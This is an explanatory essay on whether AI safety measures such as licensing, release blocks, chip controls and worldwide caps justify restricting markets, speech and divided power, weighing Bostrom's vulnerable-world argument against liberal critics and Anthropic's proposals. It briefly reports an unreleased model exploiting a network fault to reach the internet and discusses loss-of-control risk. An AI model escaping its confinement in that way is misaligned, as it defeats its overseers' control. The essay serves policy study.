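# Whether AI safety measures that restrict liberal institutions are justified

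## Which liberal institutions are at stake, and which AI safety measures restrict them?

AI safety measures are laws, technical requirements and agreements meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many place only light duties on AI companies, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting when something goes wrong. Others would let a government stop a product's release, decide who may buy advanced computer chips, block the publication of research findings, or place all of the most advanced AI development under one authority. Such powers restrict freedoms that democratic societies normally protect. Critics argue that losing those freedoms would be dangerous in itself, and that the worst outcome is a tyranny nobody can remove. Proponents reply that some dangers from AI are so severe, or could arrive so fast, that markets, courts and elections would respond too late.

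Official opinion on AI safety has shifted widely and quickly. In August 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cited a statement on AI by the Group of Seven leading democracies that never used the word "safety". It also noted that the US Congress had considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal laws to replace them. By December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals before it, each of which would give the federal government power to block dangerous models.

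### Markets, speech and divided power

*Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy as the way to govern the far future, defines liberalism by two sets of institutions, the market and democratic government. Democratic government here includes both elections and structural devices such as the separation of powers. Individual rights of property, contract, speech and voting settle the details of how markets and democracies work. "Liberal" in this sense does not mean left-wing, as it does in American usage, and it allows a great deal of regulation, since every advanced liberal country mixes these institutions in its own proportions. The definition treats rights mainly as a means of making these institutions work. Many liberals hold that a right to speak or to own things matters whatever it produces, and this difference will affect how much weight a loss of liberty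 deserves.

Open markets are supposed to protect against the ignorance of any single planner. The knowledge an economy depends on is spread among millions of people, and much of it is tacit, meaning that the workers and customers who have it could not write it down. Goldstein and Salib, following Friedrich Hayek, argue that prices reveal this knowledge because people show what they want and can do when they choose among real offers. They contrast this with the Soviet Union, which struggled to use labour and capital well, stagnated and collapsed. Competition also guards against stagnation, since rivals displace firms that stop improving. On this view, an open market in AI would lead many developers to try many approaches, and a customer who distrusted one developer could go elsewhere.

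Free expression guards against errors that people in authority have missed or would rather not hear about. John Stuart Mill, John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas each argued, in different ways, that a society improves its beliefs and morals when citizens have to defend them in public against people who disagree. Science depends on similar public criticism. Publishing research lets strangers find flaws in a method, including a safety technique, or in a government's reasons for a ban.

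Dispersing power protects against tyranny and against mistakes that would otherwise become permanent. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on rebalancing power in the age of AI, traces the separation of powers and federalism to this purpose. Both deliberately divide authority, while bills of rights limit whoever holds it. Elections add a modest but valuable form of correction. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters can notice things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. Private power raises the same worry, because a company that alone controlled an essential technology could escape correction as thoroughly as a dictator could. A measure that takes power from companies may therefore disperse it or may only transfer it to someone else.

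### The dangers that safety measures address

Most of the disputed measures concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. This definition is sensible as description, but if a statute uses it, somebody must keep redrawing the line, and whoever does so decides which companies the law covers.

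Developers train and run these models with compute, meaning specialised chips and processing time on them. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit open-weight models with large benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources. They add that nobody can recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that it can run where no one monitors it. They also put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which explains why regulators find it convenient to target the few companies and chip suppliers at the frontier.

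Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of this risk into four groups: malicious use, competitive races that push companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that escape control. The last of these stems from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. As an example of malicious use, the paper describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. These were only designs on a computer. Making and spreading a poison takes further skill and materials, and the worry is that AI will supply more of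 that skill.

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal from one danger to the next. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They also judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but their evidence stops in December 2025. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recounts that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model exploited a network fault to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused some of its training. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but safety researchers had warned about events of this kind. Qiao and colleagues, writing in November 2026, find that crime, false information and failures in critical systems already do real harm,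 while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The most restrictive measures therefore tend to address the least understood dangers.

### A ladder of measures

The measures form a rough ladder, from those that restrict least to those that restrict most.

| Measure | What it does | Institution it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Markets, lightly: firms lose some secrecy |
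| Mandatory testing | Evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities | Markets: delay and cost, which small firms feel most |
| Power to block a release | An official or a judge can keep a model from the public | Property and contract, and the limits on official discretion |
| Limits on open weights | Developers may not let the public download certain models | Expression, and the spread of AI into many hands |
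| Chip controls | Governments decide who may buy advanced chips | Freedom to trade |
| Publication limits | Researchers may not publish certain findings | Expression, through prior restraint: the state stops speech before it happens |
| A single national project | One state-led effort builds the most capable AI | Competition, and the separation of political from economic power |
| A worldwide cap | States together forbid AI development beyond a set scale | Markets and research everywhere, and each country's freedom to choose differently |

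California, New York and Illinois have already enacted the lowest rung, transparency and incident-reporting laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The three federal proposals of late 2026 cover the next two rungs. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations do the testing, while the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. MONITOR goes furthest on release, because it would require a licence before any advanced model could reach the public. SAFE would also let a federal testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, a power that fits no single rung. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research, which comes close to a national version of the cap at the top of the ladder.

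*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of two research communities, identifies open weights as the central point of disagreement over how much centralised control is justified. Researchers concerned mainly with misuse favour staged or partial release, while those concerned mainly with power ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Chip controls are already policy, and Kraus notes that the Biden administration expanded them to slow China's AI development.

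The clearest texts on the top rungs are proposals. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to develop AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the worldwide cap most fully. It would halt dangerous advances in capability and restrict some AI research, while preserving access to current, safe applications. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates this premise. Readers will find the cap proportionate if they accept the premise, but if they reject it they will find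 almost nothing on the upper rungs acceptable.

### Regulation that liberal theory endorses

A measure can be on this ladder and still be liberal. Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), permits a society to coerce adults to prevent harm, or a definite risk of harm, to others. Mill applied it to the sale of poisons, which can be used innocently or for murder. He accepted warning labels and a register of buyers, their purchases and their stated purposes, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in all cases because that would burden every honest buyer. These requirements closely parallel disclosure duties and licences for AI. An important difference is that a poisoner in Mill's day could kill a household, whereas the harm that AI safety measures address may have no such limit.

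Economics provides another liberal argument for safety measures. Markets fail when prices leave out costs that sellers push onto outsiders. The usual remedy is liability, which makes the seller pay for the damage, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a release has a probability *p* of causing damage *H*, and the company owns assets worth *A*, society bears an expected cost of *p* × *H*, but the company can expect to pay at most *p* × *A* whenever *H* exceeds *A*. If a company worth $100 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion and the expected liability is at most $100 million, a hundredth as much. Compulsory insurance might close the gap, but Lorica doubts that insurers could price risks for which they have so little historical data. Races between developers are another market failure, because each may neglect safety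 for fear of the others even when all would prefer to go slowly. So a person with conventional liberal views can support testing, security standards, and perhaps a power to stop a release.

Other measures weaken the institutions themselves by removing the means people would use to discover and undo a mistake, such as rival developers, open criticism, or a court that can overrule the official in charge. People harmed by an expensive testing rule can still publish its costs and campaign for repeal, whereas a ban on publication can hide the evidence against the ban itself.

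Much of the argument is about which side of this line a measure falls on, and that often depends on how it is drafted. The Senate draft of September 2026 included a duty of care, an ordinary liberal regulation under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The same draft would have let the government block a release, after which the company could go to federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under a rival text from the AI developer Anthropic, the government would first have to persuade a judge that a release posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). The two proposals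 differ in who must act first and who is harmed by delay. Neely also raises the obvious suspicion about a company drafting a test that it would have to pass.

A measure's label can also mislead readers about what it restricts. In July 2026, a month after the US government had issued an order against Anthropic's models, the White House was close to completing a "voluntary" system for reviewing models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the system was voluntary among the open questions. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licence as in effect a formal version of the administration's existing practice. If they are right, the Act would put an existing power into law, and might restrain it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow,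 suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). This is a safety feature for a company that runs its model on its own computers, but if the duty extended to copies that other people run, no developer could meet it and still release open weights.

Even a mild rule can centralise power. The September draft would have overridden state AI laws, removing whatever burdens they impose but also the chance for fifty states to correct mistakes through their own laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. None of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws.

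### Three different objections

Critics of restrictive AI safety measures often combine three objections that need separate answers. The first is that a measure is ineffective because it barely lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. The second is that the loss of speech, property or self-government outweighs even a substantial reduction in that probability. The third is that the measure is dangerous because it raises the probability of some other catastrophe, such as permanent tyranny, by more than it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the third objection is correct, even someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe should reject the measure.

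Lorica's objections are mostly about effectiveness. A pause on self-improving AI needs a definition of self-improvement, and Lorica asks whether an engineer who uses a coding assistant to tidy up a training program would break the law. Private testing firms might repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgages while taking fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a related case against compulsory testing in December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that a country that legislates alone could lose access to foreign technology. Better drafting or wider agreement would answer these objections, which are not reasons to think the measures wrong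 in principle.

Senator Ted Cruz objected on grounds of liberty in April 2025, when he accused an AI policy organisation of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that amounted to censorship about race and gender. By September 2026 he was one of three senators negotiating the draft that included the power to block releases, and he said its subject was biological and nuclear threats. These positions can be consistent, because a person can reject safety rules about what a model may say on politics but accept rules about weapons, where the harm to others is much clearer.

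The most ambitious claim is that a measure raises catastrophic risk. It applies the proponents' own standard, since Hendrycks and colleagues already count a permanent dystopia among existential catastrophes. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also support it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single national project, warns that an incautious and insecure project might damage national security more than the status quo does. Goldstein and Salib make a broader version of the claim. They observe that the best-known argument that AI could permanently lock in one set of values assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance, and that elections, divided powers and individual rights exist partly to stop such an institution from forming.

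Evidence for one of these objections can count against another. If states could evade a worldwide cap, the authority enforcing it is less likely to be strong enough to dominate the world. Both predictions could still be true if the authority closely controlled ordinary researchers but missed a secret military laboratory. General distrust of central power is not enough to show that enforcement would fail in that particular way.

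## Why do some argue that AI risk calls for central control?

Arguments for central control, which means placing decisions about AI in one authority or a very few, usually start from a general worry that some technology may turn out to be so destructive that no society can safely leave it in many hands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this worry in the most detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper mentions AI only in passing, but its reasoning easily extends to AI, and critics of central control often take it as their main target.

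### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people don't inspect the balls before drawing them and can't put them back.

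Bostrom's main example of that luck is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have such weapons. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that some glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but it could not have explained the ban without revealing the secret, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Among the millions who could then destroy a city, a few would have done so out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people flee the cities, and the police raid homes and pay informants to find forbidden materials.

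Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly that of the world today, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to act together when their vital security interests conflict. Motives vary widely too. Many people and governments act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

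"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, which today is more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. American AI bills use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The definition in *The Frontier Act*, from the Office of Representative Trahan, starts at a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Powers that might be worth granting to save a billion lives need a separate justification when the harm is a thousand or a million times smaller.

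### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom uses the term "Type-1 vulnerability" for cases where mass destruction becomes too easy, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. What counts as too easy depends on how much harm one success would do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could spend the year making a disease that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one such group has to succeed. The fear that AI will help novices make biological weapons is a concern about this type of vulnerability.

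In Type-2 vulnerabilities, ordinary incentives push people to do harm, even if they aren't fanatics. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors face these incentives. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines. Whoever struck first would escape retaliation, so the fear of being attacked first might be enough to start a war. In Type-2b, very many people each do something slightly harmful. Global warming would be an example if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.

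A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that well-meaning people would cause even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they had misjudged the danger. In 1954 American scientists misjudged a bomb test, predicting that it would yield 6 megatons when it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation was correct.

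Bostrom distinguishes these kinds of vulnerability because a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, close surveillance of citizens may stop a terrorist, but it does nothing about two governments with reasons to attack each other. Bostrom also observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states with great control over their own people.

### From vulnerability to surveillance

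Bostrom argues for preventive policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Governments can slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he favours, but this only delays disaster if attack stays easier than defence. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

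The remaining option in a Type-1 case is to catch nearly everyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software examines the recordings and sends suspicious ones to officers, who can dispatch the police. He calculates that at $140 per person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. A country that refused to take part because it valued privacy would endanger everyone else, so a global authority would also need the power to compel it. In a Type-2a case, the authority would have to restrain the governments themselves.

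Bostrom also argues that there may be too little time to build a surveillance system after a dangerous discovery. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build and international agreement can take longer. The Cold War powers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them and still made only limited progress on disarmament over several decades. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone who seized control of the system could use it, and suggests a design that requires several independent bodies to consent before it can operate.

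Bostrom says that the vulnerabilities give a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also lists dangers on the other side, including a world government that falls to a bad ideology and never permits an alternative, but he declines to weigh them. Readers have often taken his argument as a recommendation, but without that weighing the paper cannot settle whether anyone should build such a system. People who cite it in favour of one still need to address the downsides.

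The capacity Bostrom wants covers only acts condemned by a very large majority and disputes between states that could end in devastation. But his hypothesis doesn't require the controlling authority to be democratic, and he accepts that, as far as this one argument goes, a single dominant superpower could supply the capacity by force.

### Counting the actors

Much of the case for central control depends on how many people could cause a disaster. Suppose each of *n* independent actors has a probability *p* of causing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* stays at 0.1%, that chance is about 0.5% with 5 actors and about 39% with 500.

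Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reasoned similarly about biological weapons. In passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reproduced, he said he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became widely possible, but he worried about the risk "added up across millions of people" and a few years. He thought unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI, since skilled ones need less help.

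The sum of 39% depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. The table changes them one at a time.

| Invented case, with 500 actors | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All independent, equally able, and facing no defence | About 39% |
| Five have full access, and the other 495 are each a hundredth as likely to succeed | About 1% |
| Defences stop nine attempts in ten | About 5% |
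| All fail together or not at all, because they depend on the same flawed system | 0.1%, though the disaster might be larger |

Limits on access and better defences can each remove most of the danger in this example, so the arithmetic is not a reason to prefer central control unless someone shows that those other safeguards would fail. Five actors at 0.1% a year each reach the same 39% after a century, so restricting a technology to a few actors only postpones the problem unless those few also become safer. The calculation also holds *p* fixed as the number of actors falls, although a government with sole control of powerful AI might use it in ways that no small company could.

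A subtler difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. Halving 500 known actors would cut the yearly chance from 39% to 22%, but Bostrom argues that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that bringing down civilisation with a new weapon might take anywhere from one such person to a great many. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, halving the number matters only when the threshold lies between the old number and the new one. That gap is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 5% of a range that spans six. Modest restrictions therefore look weak, which helps to explain why Bostrom ends up with policing that almost nobody could evade.

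Even honest laboratories with good intentions could release a dangerous model. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which people with the same goals judge the evidence differently and the most optimistic of them acts for everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes it is 64%. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so one mistake is enough to make it permanently available. This is a good argument for making laboratories consult each other, or for letting an outside body overrule the most confident one.

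### The race between developers

A separate argument applies even if only two companies can build the most capable models. A developer that is cautious loses time and customers, while the risk from carelessness falls on everyone.

Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If both test their models thoroughly, each gets $50 billion. If one skips the tests and releases early, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. If both skip them, each gets $50 billion again. Suppose also that each untested release adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion and the rest of society $10 trillion. Skipping the tests gains a company $30 billion whatever its rival does, and adds only $1 billion to its own expected loss, so both skip them. Both companies can then expect to end up slightly poorer than if they had tested, and the rest of society faces an expected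 loss of about $200 billion.

Bostrom treats a race to build superhuman AI as a real case of the Type-2a problem. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to somebody willing to take more risk. In his variation on the Manhattan Project, the project's leaders think there is a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and need ten years to rule it out. They might still go ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Even a well-intentioned developer faces this pressure, and may feel it more strongly if it believes its rivals are reckless.

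The example leaves out that customers may avoid a careless company and that a serious accident can ruin its reputation. These restraints make early release less profitable when the risk is of ordinary faults. They are weaker when the feared harm is rare and enormous, because a company may release products carelessly for years without a visible accident.

The argument about the number of actors supports letting fewer people hold a dangerous capability. The race argument supports a different kind of control, because a common rule with a credible enforcer can be enough to stop a race without reducing the number of competitors. A single national project would end the race inside one country but might speed up the race with other countries. A national testing law would not bind other countries either, which is why some proponents want a worldwide treaty.

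### Replies to Bostrom

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) defends political liberty and fast technological progress. To answer Bostrom on his own terms, he sets aside their other benefits and asks only whether a global surveillance state would make catastrophe less likely. He argues that such a state is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing that risk, and that it would itself be a grave danger.

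Tabarrok argues that it is unnecessary because dangerous technologies can have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, good protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered disease without anyone watching laboratories. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, many people innovating quickly are more likely to find it in time than a few people working slowly. Bostrom would accept part of this, since he says that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable. But he defines a Type-1 vulnerability as existing only where the available protection is inadequate, so Tabarrok is in effect claiming that such cases are rare or brief.

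That claim may be right for many technologies, but an antidote still has to be produced and distributed after it is discovered. An attacker may need to release a disease only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. If both are discovered on the same day, and the attack takes a month to prepare while the vaccine takes a year to manufacture and distribute, the attack could come eleven months before everyone is protected. Faster progress helps if it shortens the vaccine's timeline more than the attack's. Tabarrok gives reasons to hope for this but no way to guarantee it.

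Tabarrok also argues from the historical record. He estimates that humanity has made hundreds of millions of inventions and discoveries without destroying itself, so the average one must be very safe. He concedes that the rate of invention is growing, so even a minute risk per invention could add up. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, raises a better objection in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a spark and set the whole surface alight, since burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. They would have learned almost nothing about this danger from centuries of safety. Dangerous weapons usually come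 from a directed search by people who understand the subject, and a long record of safe inventions is weak evidence about what such a search will find.

Tabarrok adds that surveillance is insufficient because a state that can prevent a disaster may not choose to. Governments subsidise farming and fossil fuels in ways that economists have long criticised, because the recipients are better organised than the scattered people who pay. A world government would face the same pressures on a larger scale. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to an arms race "becomes trivial", because the authority would forbid destructive use. Most of the difficulty lies in making governance effective, and Tabarrok is right that the paper does not explain how to keep such an authority devoted to its purpose. Still, the failures of existing governments support both Bostrom's argument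 that separate states cannot handle a black ball and Tabarrok's that a larger state could not either.

His most serious charge is that states are themselves a source of danger. Governments have carried out many of the worst massacres in history, and a state whose task was to stay in control for centuries would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back progress and develop terrible weapons for its own use. Bostrom acknowledges this danger in a note, where he describes rulers with an automated police force killing much of their own population as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability. If that counts as a vulnerability, central control can create the kind of catastrophe it is supposed to prevent, and calling it the cautious choice requires comparing the probability that it causes one with the probability that it prevents one.

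Tabarrok adds that if governments banned a cheaper method of enriching uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would comply, but the states most likely to build bombs would carry on. A ban can therefore leave a technology mainly with the people most likely to misuse it. How far this applies to AI depends on whether a restriction can be enforced against those who don't want to comply. The objection is weaker for a restriction on equipment that very few factories can make than for a rule that companies can evade by moving abroad.

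Nielsen takes a position between the two. He calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin nearly inevitable, even with policing as limited as today's. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life and now doubts that completely open research can continue forever, but he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions. He thinks markets undersupply safety because it is close to a public good, which protects people whether or not they have paid for it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harms they cause, including harms from models they release openly. Such a tax suits damage that an official can measure much better than it suits a catastrophe, as Nielsen partly acknowledges when he separates immediate harms from future ones.

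Bostrom and Tabarrok disagree less about modest measures than about the Panopticon. Bostrom suggests starting with partial protections, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA to order, so that not everyone can own a synthesis machine. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of specific technologies might reduce risk, but doubts that governments would regulate AI well.

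### Amodei's moderate version

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues for government power that stops well short of worldwide surveillance. He sees the central problem as AI moving faster than legislation. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei had earlier supported much lighter rules, for reasons that many liberals share. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that AI might help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Regulators often lack the knowledge to judge trade-offs well, and a law written too early might demand useless work and miss the real threat. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, though a company can revise its policy far more easily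 than a legislature can amend a law. Amodei says that a fixed list of requirements can easily put 95% of the compliance effort into things that matter very little. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) likewise criticised people who had demanded "extreme actions" in those years without evidence to justify them.

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws as a compromise, so that legislators could later use the disclosed information to write narrower and better rules. Amodei now believes that this stage is over. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws he considers a threat to banks, infrastructure and national security. He thinks biological risks may come soon, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may follow shortly after. The evidence is much stronger for the risk of cyberattacks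 than for the other two, which were still forecasts when he wrote.

He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. An outside evaluator would test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable danger, the government could block or reverse a release. The evaluator could be a public agency or a private organisation authorised and inspected by the government. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a plan under which the evaluator could not stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls Anthropic's proposal "a sharply different answer".

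The accompanying policy framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most companies would never meet these conditions. The framework adds that regulators may need a threshold based on capability, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

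Amodei wants the power to block releases to come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the framework offers several forms of it:

- The agency could have to sue and persuade a court before it could impose a penalty. In an emergency it might act first, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. Its own opinion that a model was dangerous would not be enough.
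- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a decision through a fast court review.

These protections answer part of the liberal objection, because they keep the power to judge a model apart from the power to punish its developer. They also make the choice of evaluator very important, since an official who could not declare a rival's model unsafe might still influence who received a licence to test it. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators publicly and assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, which would help if the ratings were fair. A larger weakness is that the framework presents the protections as options that legislators can "mix and match", so Congress could adopt the power to block and leave out the court.

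Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules it proposes. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that the company had filed a draft for a stock market listing that month and released a new model that week. It also found "Cold War logic" in Amodei's wish for an alliance of democracies that would deny advanced chips to its adversaries. Despite this commercial interest, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that the company wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous national standard.

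Amodei differs from Bostrom most over when to act. He wants rules for the dangers now emerging and preparation for stricter rules, which might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft. Bostrom would reply that some dangers give no usable warning. Biological attacks may give less warning than cyberattacks, many of which do limited damage and let defenders learn from each one. Amodei also notes that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and that the worst outcome could be much more severe. His step-by-step approach is therefore least reliable for biological attacks, the danger that worries him most.

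## Could restrictive safety measures themselves lead to catastrophe?

Tabarrok's warning about a controlling state concerned technology in general. Applied to AI, it depends on several claims. A restriction severe enough to stop every dangerous AI system needs a powerful enforcer, who would then control something everybody else needs, either the chips or the most capable models. Somebody may seize this power, or its holders may abuse it, and advanced AI could then make the abuse permanent. The catastrophe requires all of these steps, so critics who treat it as the likely result of any AI regulation are overstating their case. It could still matter even if it is unlikely, since the AI disasters that restrictions are meant to prevent may also be unlikely.

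### From enforcement to tyranny

Enforcing strict controls on AI chips could require more intrusion than monitoring uranium, although supporters of such controls often compare the two. Governments have monitored uranium for decades without intruding much on daily life. Uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can follow it to the power station and ignore the homes and factories that use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, and the same chip might serve a drug company, a film studio or a forbidden training run. Unless chips can reveal the forbidden run and nothing else, the enforcer has to look into a great deal of lawful activity.

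The amount of surveillance needed to enforce limits on AI depends on how much it costs to train a dangerous model. While only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, inspectors may need to watch only a few large data centres. If training a dangerous model comes to require less computation, they will have to watch smaller and smaller machines to provide the same protection. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, points out that people train models on the same kind of graphics chips they use for computer games, and that volunteers could link their home machines over the internet. He concludes that complete enforcement would require surveillance of all computers. Home machines are a poor substitute for a data centre, so this isn't an immediate problem for a cap on frontier models, but it would eventually become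 one for a permanent ban.

Howard's main concern is control of the models themselves. He was responding to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. A general-purpose model can be used for almost anything, so a developer can rule out misuse only by keeping the model and offering the public a narrow service. People with full access can retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build a better one, while everyone else gets filtered answers. If AI becomes extremely powerful, so will these insiders. A licensing board would decide who the insiders were, and Howard expects ambitious people to compete for seats on it and for jobs at the licensed companies. Others would steal the models. The public would then be at a disadvantage to large companies, governments and criminals.

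Howard prefers rules on how people use AI, together with disclosure, because he believes that developing a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. OpenAI's September 2026 incident, in which an unreleased model reached the internet, is evidence against that belief, and rules that cover only public uses would not apply to such an event. His point about unequal access doesn't depend on this belief and still needs an answer.

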